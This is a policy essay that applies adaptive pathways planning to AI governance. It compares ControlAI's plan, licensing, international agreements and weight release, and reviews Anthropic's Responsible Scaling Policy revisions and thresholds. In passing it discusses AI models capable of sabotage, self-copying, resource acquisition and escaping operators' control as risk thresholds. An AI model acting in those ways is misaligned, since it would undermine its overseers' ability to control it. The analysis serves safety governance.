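Several pairs of measures in the first table could easily fail together. A president who opposes a law against dangerous development is unlikely to ban it by decree. A country that turns away inspectors may also refuse monitored chips. One reader of *A Narrow Path* objected that governments cannot easily stop progress in algorithms by watching large data centres. If someone found a way to train a dangerous model on little hardware, data centre limits and export controls would both become much less effective. A good substitute therefore depends on different people and technical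 assumptions from the measure it would replace.

A single event can also make many links fail at once. If there is a 20 per cent chance that relations between the United States and China break down completely and block every route, the 78 per cent falls to 63 per cent, and adding more substitutes of the same kind cannot raise it above 80 per cent.

But multiplying six 80 per cent chances may underestimate the odds that ControlAI's plan succeeds. A government that passes the first law has shown that it takes the danger seriously, so it is more likely to enforce the law and negotiate abroad. If the first step has an 80 per cent chance and each later one 95 per cent, the chance that all six succeed is 62 per cent. The multiplication shows how much depends on the later steps, but it is not evidence that the plan has a one-in-four chance.

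There is better evidence that links can weaken with time. One Phase 0 condition is that AI systems should not improve other AI systems. A reader thought this would be too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful. ControlAI replied that the condition covered only systems that computers find by mathematical optimisation, not software that people write. The reader pointed out that this still seemed to cover nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT.

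By late 2026, companies had been using AI for parts of AI research for years, according to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes this remark and Amodei's proposal that companies wait before using a much stronger new model to develop its successors. This waiting period is a weaker, partial substitute for ControlAI's condition, but a government could adopt it without first ending a common practice.

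Substitutes have also helped failing policies work outside AI. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, local officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. Enforcement improved only when the central government sent its own inspectors, who bypassed the local authorities.

The premise about cost needs the most care. Even if failure means extinction, so that almost any expense seems justified, a campaign for a substitute may take people and political attention from the main measure. Suppose preparing two routes lowers each one's chance of success. If they fail independently, having both is still better than having one route with an 80 per cent chance, as long as each has a chance above about 55 per cent. If their failures are strongly correlated, each route's chance has to stay much closer to 80 per cent.

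A substitute also adds less when the rest of the plan is fragile. Adding one for a single link out of six raises the chance of success from 26 to 31 per cent. If the other five links already have substitutes, adding the sixth raises it from 65 to 78 per cent. An organisation that has the resources for only one substitute may therefore do better to improve its weakest link instead.

### An illustrative map for AI

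A pathways map needs a testable objective. In this example, the objective is that no dangerous AI model goes into use, even inside the company that made it, until outsiders have confirmed that its safeguards work and its operators can shut it down. "Dangerous" here means able to help cause mass casualties or to escape its operators' control. A real government would have to turn that into specific tests.

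The following map is only an illustration. No government has adopted it, and nobody has measured its tipping points.

| Measure | Tipping condition | Signpost | Preparation needed now | What it closes off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published company frameworks | A leading developer uses a dangerous model without the safeguards it promised | Time between a model becoming dangerous and outsiders confirming its safeguards | Access for outside testers and protection for whistleblowers | Little, unless a company releases a dangerous model's weights |
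| Pre-release licensing | Dangerous use begins before release or beyond the regulator's reach | Length of internal use before a licensing decision | Agreed tests, legal powers and trained staff | Release of models that fail, and perhaps some small developers |
| Domestic limit on the speed of development | The country has used up its lead over foreign rivals | Time by which foreign models trail on the same tests | Monitoring inside companies and talks with rivals | Other uses of the lead |
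| International agreement | A country could build a dangerous model before the others could detect it and respond | Estimated time needed to do so, and the number of chips missing | A register of advanced chips and tested inspection methods | Independent national programmes above the agreed limits |

The measure already in use is the published company framework, which sets out how a developer will test its models and when it will add safeguards. New laws in California and New York require large developers to publish these frameworks, but according to *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits*, neither law gives anyone the power to block a release. A government that noticed the first tipping condition had been met would therefore need another measure ready.

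Licensing requires a lot of preparation. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed US federal framework and found no agreed way to evaluate loss of control, AI that improves itself, or even the ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons. The framework would leave a government centre to develop these methods later with the companies it evaluates. The institute also notes that, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident. If defining dangerous AI takes as long, licensing would have a lead time of at least four years, so the government would have to start well before company frameworks fail.

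ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the US government, proposes three licences that would have regulators step in before release. Developers would need one to train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations, data centres would need one to operate above 10¹⁷ calculations a second, and companies would need one to build applications on a licensed model. A data centre running just under its limit would take more than three years to reach the training threshold (10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁸ seconds), which provides a safety margin. If better algorithms cut the calculations needed for a dangerous model to a tenth, the margin would fall to about four months. The regulator could use that margin as another signpost.

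A domestic limit can start sooner if a government already has the powers to impose it, but it doesn't last. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

Suppose a rival is 12 months behind, and the limit slows domestic development to half the rival's speed. The rival catches up in 24 months. If an international agreement takes 18 months to negotiate and put into effect, the government has to begin talks within six months of imposing the limit. If the rival is only six months behind, it catches up in 12 months, and the government has to begin talks six months before imposing the limit. So a government that treats the agreement as a later phase could miss its decision point before the domestic limit shows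 any sign of failing.

For the agreement itself, *A Narrow Path* borrows the idea of breakout time from nuclear arms control. Breakout time is how long a country would need to build a prohibited weapon, or here a prohibited model, after deciding to break the rules. If inspectors need six months to notice and other governments need another six to respond, an agreement with a breakout time of nine months no longer works, even if every member is still obeying it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit large training runs and dangerous research. Its inspectors would track AI chips and check how members use them. The restrictions on research are meant to keep the breakout time from shrinking as algorithms improve.

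These measures are combined more often than flood measures are. ControlAI's international agency would check that each country enforces its own licences, so licensing has to continue after the agreement begins. A switch on this map usually means adding a measure, as when medium ships were added to the existing dredging on the Waas.

A government could introduce licensing and then seek an agreement, which is close to ControlAI's order. Or it could impose a speed limit quickly and negotiate while its lead lasts. If talks failed, it could lift the limit and rely on licensing. *Keep the Future Human* includes a similar exit. The US government would ask companies to stop training runs above 10²⁷ calculations and urge other countries to do the same, making clear that it might lift the pause if they refused.

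### Releasing model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Once a developer publishes the weights and people download them, nobody can recall every copy, so a government cannot reverse the release the way it can repeal a licensing law or leave an agreement.

All the measures on the map rely on knowing who operates a dangerous model. Once the model's weights are public, a regulator can still restrict large data centres and future releases, but it cannot make every user keep the safeguards on that model. It would have to protect possible targets or watch users much more closely. Miotti similarly argues on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that the more widely powerful AI spreads, the more surveillance governments will need to keep the world stable.

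The lock-in applies only to that model and whatever people build from it. Most released models may never be dangerous. Keeping weights private leaves outside researchers with less to study and users more dependent on a few companies.

A developer can try to limit the risk by waiting. Suppose a year's delay would deprive users of benefits worth 10, and the model has a 2 per cent chance of causing harm worth 1,000. The expected harm is 20, so waiting is worthwhile if a year of testing would certainly reveal the danger. If testing would reveal it only 40 per cent of the time, waiting prevents expected harm of 8, which is less than the 10 in benefits lost.

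The trigger for withholding weights also has to be set below the dangerous level of ability, because people may later make a released model more capable, for example by training it further or connecting it to better tools. A model that is safe at release could become dangerous two years later, when the developer can no longer withdraw it. For the storm barrier, the council subtracted the expected rise during construction. Here the regulator would have to subtract all the improvement that users might make while copies remain in use, which is much harder to estimate.

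### AI 2040: choices and events

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, is a plan with branches. It describes a future in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In Plan A, AI research becomes public and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. To discourage cheating, the great powers also accept that each could destroy the other's AI computers.

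The main branches are choices. Buteau's *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast* describes the central one as a decision between racing ahead, sabotaging rivals, slowing down, shutting development down or making a deal. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that in Plan A itself, the United States makes only good choices, while other countries behave naturally and sometimes try to obstruct it. At least one smaller branch begins with an event that Washington does not choose, a secret Chinese project during the deal, though it would be a choice for Beijing.

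A pathways map needs both measures and events, because the planner chooses a new measure when an event shows that the old one is failing. Lifland comes close to this in connecting Plan A to Plan B. Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. It should move to Plan B only if the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race. Under Plan B, it would develop AI as slowly as it can without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

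This gives Plan B a condition, but it hardly works as a trigger, because negotiators can nearly always ask for another month and "seem determined" is as hard to measure as how "frequently" a lake falls short. The American lead could provide a deadline, since Plan B needs some of that lead to remain. If the pause stops American progress completely while China continues, a 12-month lead will be gone in 12 months. A government that wanted to keep four months for Plan B would have to decide within eight.

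The order of the plans also matters. If talks fail at the start, the United States still has whatever lead the pause has not used up. If the deal begins and collapses five years later, the research will be public and many foreign companies will have caught up, so the United States may no longer have a lead that lets it go slowly. Publishing research is as hard to undo as publishing weights. It may still be worth doing, because open research makes secret projects less valuable and easier to understand, but a map would show that Plan B becomes much harder to reach afterward.

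### Proposals to use these methods for AI

*Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, already proposes planning for AI with methods made for such uncertainty. It introduces the methods to AI governance researchers and shows how simulation models could help them find robust policies. It suggests modelling governments, companies and users as agents with their own aims, and testing policies in tens of thousands of scenarios. Its two examples, on fairness and existential risk, are rough sketches.

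A 2026 project proposal names DAPP explicitly and calls for software or a consultancy to help think tanks find where their policies fail, choose signposts and draw pathways maps. It would also prepare them for sudden shocks, such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that cut off the supply of advanced chips. The proposal says there was no known work of this kind in AI governance. It also warns that if several think tanks adapt the same model, they may all overlook the same danger. This is the problem of correlated substitutes again, since ten plans from one faulty model offer much less protection than ten plans developed separately.

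In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), Robert Lempert of RAND, who helped develop Robust Decision Making, argues more generally that relying on predictions can undermine trust and lead to poor decisions when experts are sure to be surprised. He recommends using several models, learning over time and involving the public. His subject is the rapid growth of human activity and its effects on the planet, so applying his argument to AI extends it.

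These proposals give reasons to try the method, but no evidence yet that it improves AI policy. Flood planners could test their maps with models of rivers, whose physics they understood fairly well. Nobody has an equally good model of how AI companies and governments will behave. An early map for AI would probably have to rely on expert judgement, and its main use would be to show where experts disagree about which steps could follow which.

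### The case for a single path

A single path is easier to agree on than a pathways map. People who cannot negotiate every detail may still coordinate around one clear demand, which economists call a focal point. ControlAI's demand has spread, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports bills for a ban in both the United States and Britain. The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders, would make the ban permanent and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). A table of tipping conditions would probably attract less support.

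The British campaign also shows where a focal point stops helping. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 members of parliament and peers asked the government to support a ban, and the government answered that this was not the right approach. Campaigners can keep pressing for the ban, as Miotti did that month in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). They could also ask for the tests and legal powers that a later ban would need, but the government might grant this smaller request and treat the matter as closed.

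A single-path roadmap also makes it easier to hold a government accountable. If the government promises a law by a certain year and misses the date, voters can see who failed. A minister with a pathways map can describe the same failure as a planned switch.

A detailed path can also reveal problems that a general strategy hides. Larsen (2026) complains in *Plan A* that most proposals for AI stay abstract to fit many possible futures, which makes their contradictions harder to find. Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2040*, wants people to write competing plans that are just as detailed. A pathways map with vague boxes would deserve the same criticism. Planners can avoid this by working through each route step by step, as the researchers did on the Waas, but that takes more work than writing one scenario.

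ControlAI argues for a single path because it believes the others lead to disaster. Miotti argues that the alternative to cooperation is for one country to force the rest to stop, which among nuclear powers means war. If he is right, the agreement has no acceptable substitute, and the premise that substitutes exist fails at the most important step. Branches could still help with the steps before the agreement, because there may be several ways to reach it, such as a treaty between the two leading powers that others join later or a set of matching national laws.

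Backcasting and a pathways map can therefore work together, as they did in the southwest of the Netherlands. Campaigners could fix one goal, such as preventing superintelligence until scientists know how to control it, while keeping several routes to that goal open. The public would have a simple demand to support. Each decision would have a date and a named person responsible for it, and officials could switch routes only by following a rule they had published in advance.

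A pathways map works only as far as people share the goal. ControlAI wants at least 20 years without superintelligence, Sanders wants a permanent ban, and Lifland wants to wait until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but agrees that governments should be able to block dangerous models. All four could start by paying for better tests and giving regulators the power to act on them. They would have to take different paths once somebody claimed to have made superintelligence safe.

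## AI companies' if-then commitments compared with adaptive pathways

Published company frameworks, the only measure on the illustrative map that is already in use, usually rest on if-then commitments, which are promises to have stated safeguards in place if an AI model reaches a stated capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Like a tipping point, an if-then commitment has a condition but no date, so people who expect dangerous models soon and people who doubt they will ever exist can both accept it.

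### Advice on chemical and biological weapons

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could act as an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, allowing many more people to make them. He calls the capability that triggers the commitment the tripwire. In this example, the tripwire is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

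The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. It must also store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep a copy. In practice, it would probably have to pause development when tests suggested that the tripwire was near.

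The parts of this commitment correspond fairly closely to the parts of an adaptive plan:

| Adaptive plan | Karnofsky's example |
|---|---|
| Tipping point | The model can coach a novice, so ordinary safeguards are no longer enough |
| Signpost | Results of tests on the model |
| Trigger | A result suggesting that the tripwire is near |
| Lead time | The time needed to build stronger safeguards and secure the weights |
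| Next measure | Those safeguards |
| Response if the next measure is late | A pause |

The signpost causes the most difficulty. The most direct test would give people without expertise a laboratory and the model, then see whether they could make the weapon, but nobody should run that test. Researchers can use a harmless microbe instead, but such experiments are slow and expensive. Most developers therefore use quick tests, such as biology questions, that are easier than the real task. A model that fails them is unlikely to be a competent adviser, but one that passes may or may not be, so the tests become much less informative as models get closer to being dangerous.

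Tests can also understate or overstate what a model can do. A model may do better with different prompts or extra tools, or it may pass only because it saw similar questions in training.

When Karnofsky wrote, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had comparable frameworks. OpenAI said it would stop developing a model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. Google DeepMind named dangerous capability levels but decided case by case which safeguards each required. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 12 companies with such frameworks by early 2026. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first, and its published revisions make it the easiest to check against experience.

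### The 2023 policy and its buffer

Anthropic's 2023 policy had tiers of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. More dangerous models needed a higher level. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would pause development and deployment.

The policy also called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) between the models Anthropic tested and the dangerous level. A later version of the policy gives ninefold growth a year as an example. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months, and because Anthropic tested every three months, it could have had as little as seven months' warning. Anthropic set its requirements for ASL-3, the first level for seriously dangerous models, in September 2023 and switched on those safeguards 20 months later, in May 2025. It might have worked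 faster in an emergency, but the comparison suggests that a company should start building safeguards before tests show that its models are nearing the dangerous level.

In October 2024, the company reviewed its first year under the policy. Anthropic (2026) lists four shortcomings in its public log:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It changed its tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
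- Some tests left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or try several times.
- In one area of risk, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The late tests were trivial, but the missing buffer was more serious because a trigger is useful only if planners know roughly how far it is from the tipping point. Anthropic said its techniques could not predict that distance with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

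Version 2.0, published the same month, replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how much models might improve. It also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, because frequent testing had left teams too little time to improve the tests. Testing less often can be a reasonable trade for better tests. But a planner who tests less often and knows less precisely how close a model is to a threshold should also start preparing earlier, and the new rules did not move preparation earlier to make up for the lost margin.

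One change in version 2.0 did bring the policy closer to adaptive planning. Anthropic had treated a model's ability to copy itself and acquire resources as a threshold for stronger safeguards, but now made it a checkpoint at which staff would run more tests and speed up their preparations. In DAPP terms, a tipping point became an early trigger. Anthropic made the change because it had decided that these abilities did not require ASL-3 at the levels it first considered.

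In version 2.1, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each tier by the time it developed models in the tier below. In May 2025, the same month that ASL-3 took effect, version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders or by insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the dangers at this level did not justify protection against them.

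Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of weapons advice was low. Nine months later, after a well-resourced trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Activating the safeguards was a reasonable response to a weak signal, since they protected the public while the risk remained unclear. The case also shows that developers may spend a long time unable to either rule out a capability or demonstrate it.

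The same problem arose with a threshold for AI research, which a model would reach if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 the company decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. As a precaution, Anthropic had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for each model clearly more capable than the earlier Opus 4.5.

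Two weeks later, it abolished the threshold.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, completely rewrote the previous policy. It dropped the entry-level researcher threshold and kept a single, more demanding threshold for AI research, which a model would meet if it could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. It also removed the implied promise to pause. The new policy specified safeguards only for the next level beyond current models, rather than the next two, because Anthropic now considered detailed lists for more distant levels too rigid.

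Anthropic gave two main reasons for the rewrite. The first was a collective action problem, because the overall risk depends on what many developers do. If Anthropic paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

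The other reason was that companies had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. Suppose the evidence is evenly balanced, and declaring the threshold reached would cost the company six months of sales. Staff could avoid that loss without lying, by asking for one more test or deciding that the evidence is not yet strong enough. The temptation grows as the consequence gets stricter, and the people judging the evidence also bear the loss.

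Removing the pause should make it easier for the company to report bad news, but it also means that such a report leads to less action. One remedy would be to let an outsider make the judgement. Anthropic moved slightly in this direction in later versions of its policy.

In place of the old tiers, the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, has four thresholds:

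| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | What every leading developer should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its ASL-3 safeguards, or better ones | Individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend safeguards of at least that strength to more uses, and advise governments on detection | Well-funded groups are not significantly more likely to cause one either |
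| Having enough access and autonomy to carry out serious sabotage | Publish the models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk | The models will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automating AI research or dramatically speeding it up | Pursue much stronger security, log and check all AI development, test the models' behaviour, and publish reports with outside review | State-backed thieves, malicious staff and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

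Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet the industry standard for known weapons and for sabotage. It states no such expectation for new weapons or automated research, the two cases where it thinks developers would probably need security strong enough to resist well-resourced attackers.

The rewrite added two regular publications. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report on how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead with them. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals. One goal was for the company to find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives this goal a target date of 1 January 2027, "moderate confidence" of success, and a completion date of 6 October 2026. Few flood plans include a confidence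 level for finishing on time. However, the roadmap is still a single list of goals, with no alternative route if a goal proves impossible.

### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix still contains a conditional version of the pause. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It no longer has to wait once it stops believing it has a significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

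Neither promise applies when a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. The company may still choose to pause, but it has not said what else it would do.

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise on which some people had based career decisions. The company could answer that the promise had always included an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

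In their assessment for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, Williams and Freund find some truth in the complaint. Anthropic gave the impression that the pause was binding, put the exception in a footnote, and did not correct people who believed the pause was binding.

They were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. In their view, Anthropic had three choices: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly. They prefer the last, partly because using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little to the danger. They also value the risk reports for covering models used only inside the company, since such models can be dangerous before any release.

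But they think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. An actual pause would have attracted attention and might have prompted governments to act, while a report in which Anthropic acknowledges high risk but defends the release probably would not. Other companies may also copy the weaker promises without publishing the reports. And because Anthropic sets its own goals and decides what to redact, it still largely assesses itself.

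Their case for honesty is persuasive, because a promise that a company will not keep gives the public false security. But the three choices leave out the one a pathways planner would look for first, a fallback that the company has prepared in advance and that is less costly than a full pause. Williams and Freund come closer when they suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum spending on safety or required its board to approve the most capable models.

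### Revisions since February 2026

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since the rewrite:

- **Version 3.1 (April)** clarified that the threshold for AI research referred to the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. It also stated that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.
- **Version 3.2 (April)** allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, to demand an outside review of a risk report and gave it the power to approve the reviewers.
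- **Version 3.3 (May)** redefined the threshold for new weapons. The test is now whether a model could replace one of a small number of leading specialists.
- **Version 3.4 (July)** excluded cases in which AI speeds up research but overall progress is constant or slowing. It also required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a risk report.

Version 3.4 was still the latest when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. None of the revisions restored the general promise to pause. Of the additions, the outside review helps most with the incentive problem, but Anthropic must commission a full review only if a risk report covers a highly capable model and omits information readers need to judge the risk, or if the trust asks for one.

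The threshold for AI research has changed more than any other. Anthropic has said that it is difficult to define a measurable point at which AI starts to improve itself rapidly. Some revision is therefore healthy, as it was for the IJsselmeer estimates, although the target there stayed the same. When a company keeps redefining the threshold, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has learned something or made the test easier to pass.

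### The November 2026 filing

As of version 3.4, Anthropic could reach the AI research threshold in either of two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it could "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation as a plausible major cause and further acceleration likely. Double the normal rate means two years' normal progress in one year, so if effective compute normally grew ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

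When Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, it had to describe the risks to investors in its filings with the US securities regulator. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of these filings. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

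One day before that announcement, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. That statement was about a single model, so it is compatible with the announcement, which was about the direction of the company's research.

Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Securities law may have created a pressure to disclose that the safety policy did not, since a company that sells shares can be sued for hiding a known risk. If so, investors helped offset the incentive to stay silent, but only because Anthropic happened to be selling shares at the time.

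Outside evaluators had already thought the threshold was close. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The policy's test is slightly different, because it compares the pace with that of progress made with little help from AI. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that models from July had plausibly crossed the threshold already, although they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

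METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner. In the example above, that factor would mean growth of about 76-fold a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two, a difference that existing methods can't reliably detect. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the July models had not crossed the line. A rule that takes effect at exactly two therefore leaves the company a great deal of discretion.

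Acting on an expectation has the same main advantage as an early-warning trigger: it leaves time to respond. Benchmarks measure existing models, so by the time benchmark results show an acceleration, the research behind it is over. The council with the storm barrier likewise starts replacing the barrier while it still works.

The council also published its trigger in advance, and anyone could read the tide gauge. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. It redacted its forecasts from what METR published, on the grounds that confidential details could help other developers move faster. The secrecy may be justified, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell how much lead time remains.

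Anthropic's response was also less definite than a trigger requires. The company wrote that it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more reports. It had already completed some preparation, including the internal search for weaknesses in its safeguards, which finished five weeks before the announcement. It is less clear whether the announcement made an outside review compulsory, because that duty applies to a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic had met the threshold without saying that any existing model had crossed it.

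On 30 November, Anthropic went further than its plan for the threshold required. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced a delay in training the next model, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused general releases of new advanced models. Anthropic's policy allowed both steps but did not list either among the actions the company would take at the threshold.

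### When the required safeguard does not exist

The California and New York laws turn part of this voluntary practice into a legal duty by requiring developers to publish frameworks. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Williams and Freund describe company frameworks as a foundation for both laws. Publication makes it harder for a company to change its promises quietly, but developers still choose their own thresholds and safeguards. Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal obligations, so it can change its Responsible Scaling Policy without changing the framework it publishes under the law.

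Neither the laws nor the policy settles what a company should do if it needs a safeguard that nobody can yet build. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic and led the rewrite, argues that the RAND Corporation's highest security level, meant to stop the best-equipped states from stealing a model, is not currently possible. On a pathways map, the company's present safeguards would end at a terminal with no line continuing from it. The 2023 policy offered only a pause at that point, while the current one contains a recommendation that Anthropic says it cannot follow alone.

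A prepared alternative could fill part of the gap. Suppose tests suggest that a model able to give dangerous weapons advice is 12 months away, while safeguards good enough for general release will take 18. Under the 2023 policy, the company would have to pause for six months, and would be strongly tempted to reinterpret its tests instead. But perhaps it could take three months to set up an isolated facility where vetted customers could use the model under close supervision. It could wait up to nine months before deciding to set up the facility, and switch to general release when the better safeguards were ready. It would lose some sales, but far fewer than in a full pause, so it would have less reason to abandon the commitment.

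Other fallbacks might include removing the dangerous knowledge from the model, asking a government to guard the weights, or pausing for a fixed period with published conditions for restarting. Each takes time to arrange, so a company that first considers them when a model crosses the threshold may be left with only the pause.

The isolated facility would not work for every threshold. A restricted release does little about the danger from automated AI research, because that danger comes from use inside the company. For that threshold, the company would need a different fallback, such as limiting which research tasks a model may do without human approval. If nothing short of a pause would keep the risk acceptable, the company should say so before it trains the model, while governments and competitors still have time to respond.

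## When AI moves faster than the measures meant to govern it

A fallback helps only if people can put it in place before the dangerous model arrives. Haasnoot and colleagues recommend pathways whose measures can take effect quickly relative to the rate of change. Flood planners often have decades, but some AI abilities have been doubling every few months, while laws can take years to pass and come into force.

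### A trigger for exponential growth

The council in the barrier example subtracted the expected rise in sea level from the barrier's limit, because the sea was rising by the same amount each year. An ability that doubles at regular intervals grows by a factor instead, so planners have to divide. If the doubling time is d and the lead time is L, the ability doubles L/d times before the new measure works. The highest safe trigger for a threshold c is therefore

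c × 2^(−L/d)

If preparation takes 18 months and the ability doubles every four months, it doubles 4.5 times in that period. That is about 23-fold growth, so people have to start preparing when the ability is at about 1/23 of the threshold. If it doubles every two months, it doubles nine times, and they have to start at 1/512 of the threshold.

In both cases they start 18 months ahead, which is not unusually early, but the AI still looks harmless at that point. In the fast scenario, the sea had already risen two-thirds of the way to the barrier's limit when the council had to act, whereas a minister who acts when the AI is at 1/512 of the threshold has very little to show a sceptical public.

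METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the best-known measure of this growth. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to each AI model's results to find the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model would succeed half the time.

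Suppose a government wants licensing to work before any model has a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and needs 18 months to set it up:

| Doubling time | Period | Trigger as a share of the threshold | Trigger in human working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Long-run trend up to 2025 | 1/6 | 27 hours |
| 185 days | 2024 | 1/8 | 21 hours |
| 135 days | First part of 2025 | 1/17 | 10 hours |
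| 4 months | METR's plot, as reported in November 2026 | 1/23 | 7 hours |
| 2 months | Hypothetical | 1/512 | 20 minutes |

The first three doubling times come from Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), and the fourth comes from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

With a four-month doubling time, this government would already be late. In February 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

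A government can also be late because it expected the wrong doubling time. If it starts preparing when models' time horizon is seven hours and the doubling time then halves, models reach the threshold after nine months instead of 18. By the time licensing starts, their time horizon is nearly two years of human work.

### How long laws take

The 18-month lead time comes from the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress that would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of the act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). If Congress took a year to pass it, the lead time would be 30 months, and with a four-month doubling time, the trigger would be 1/181 of the threshold.

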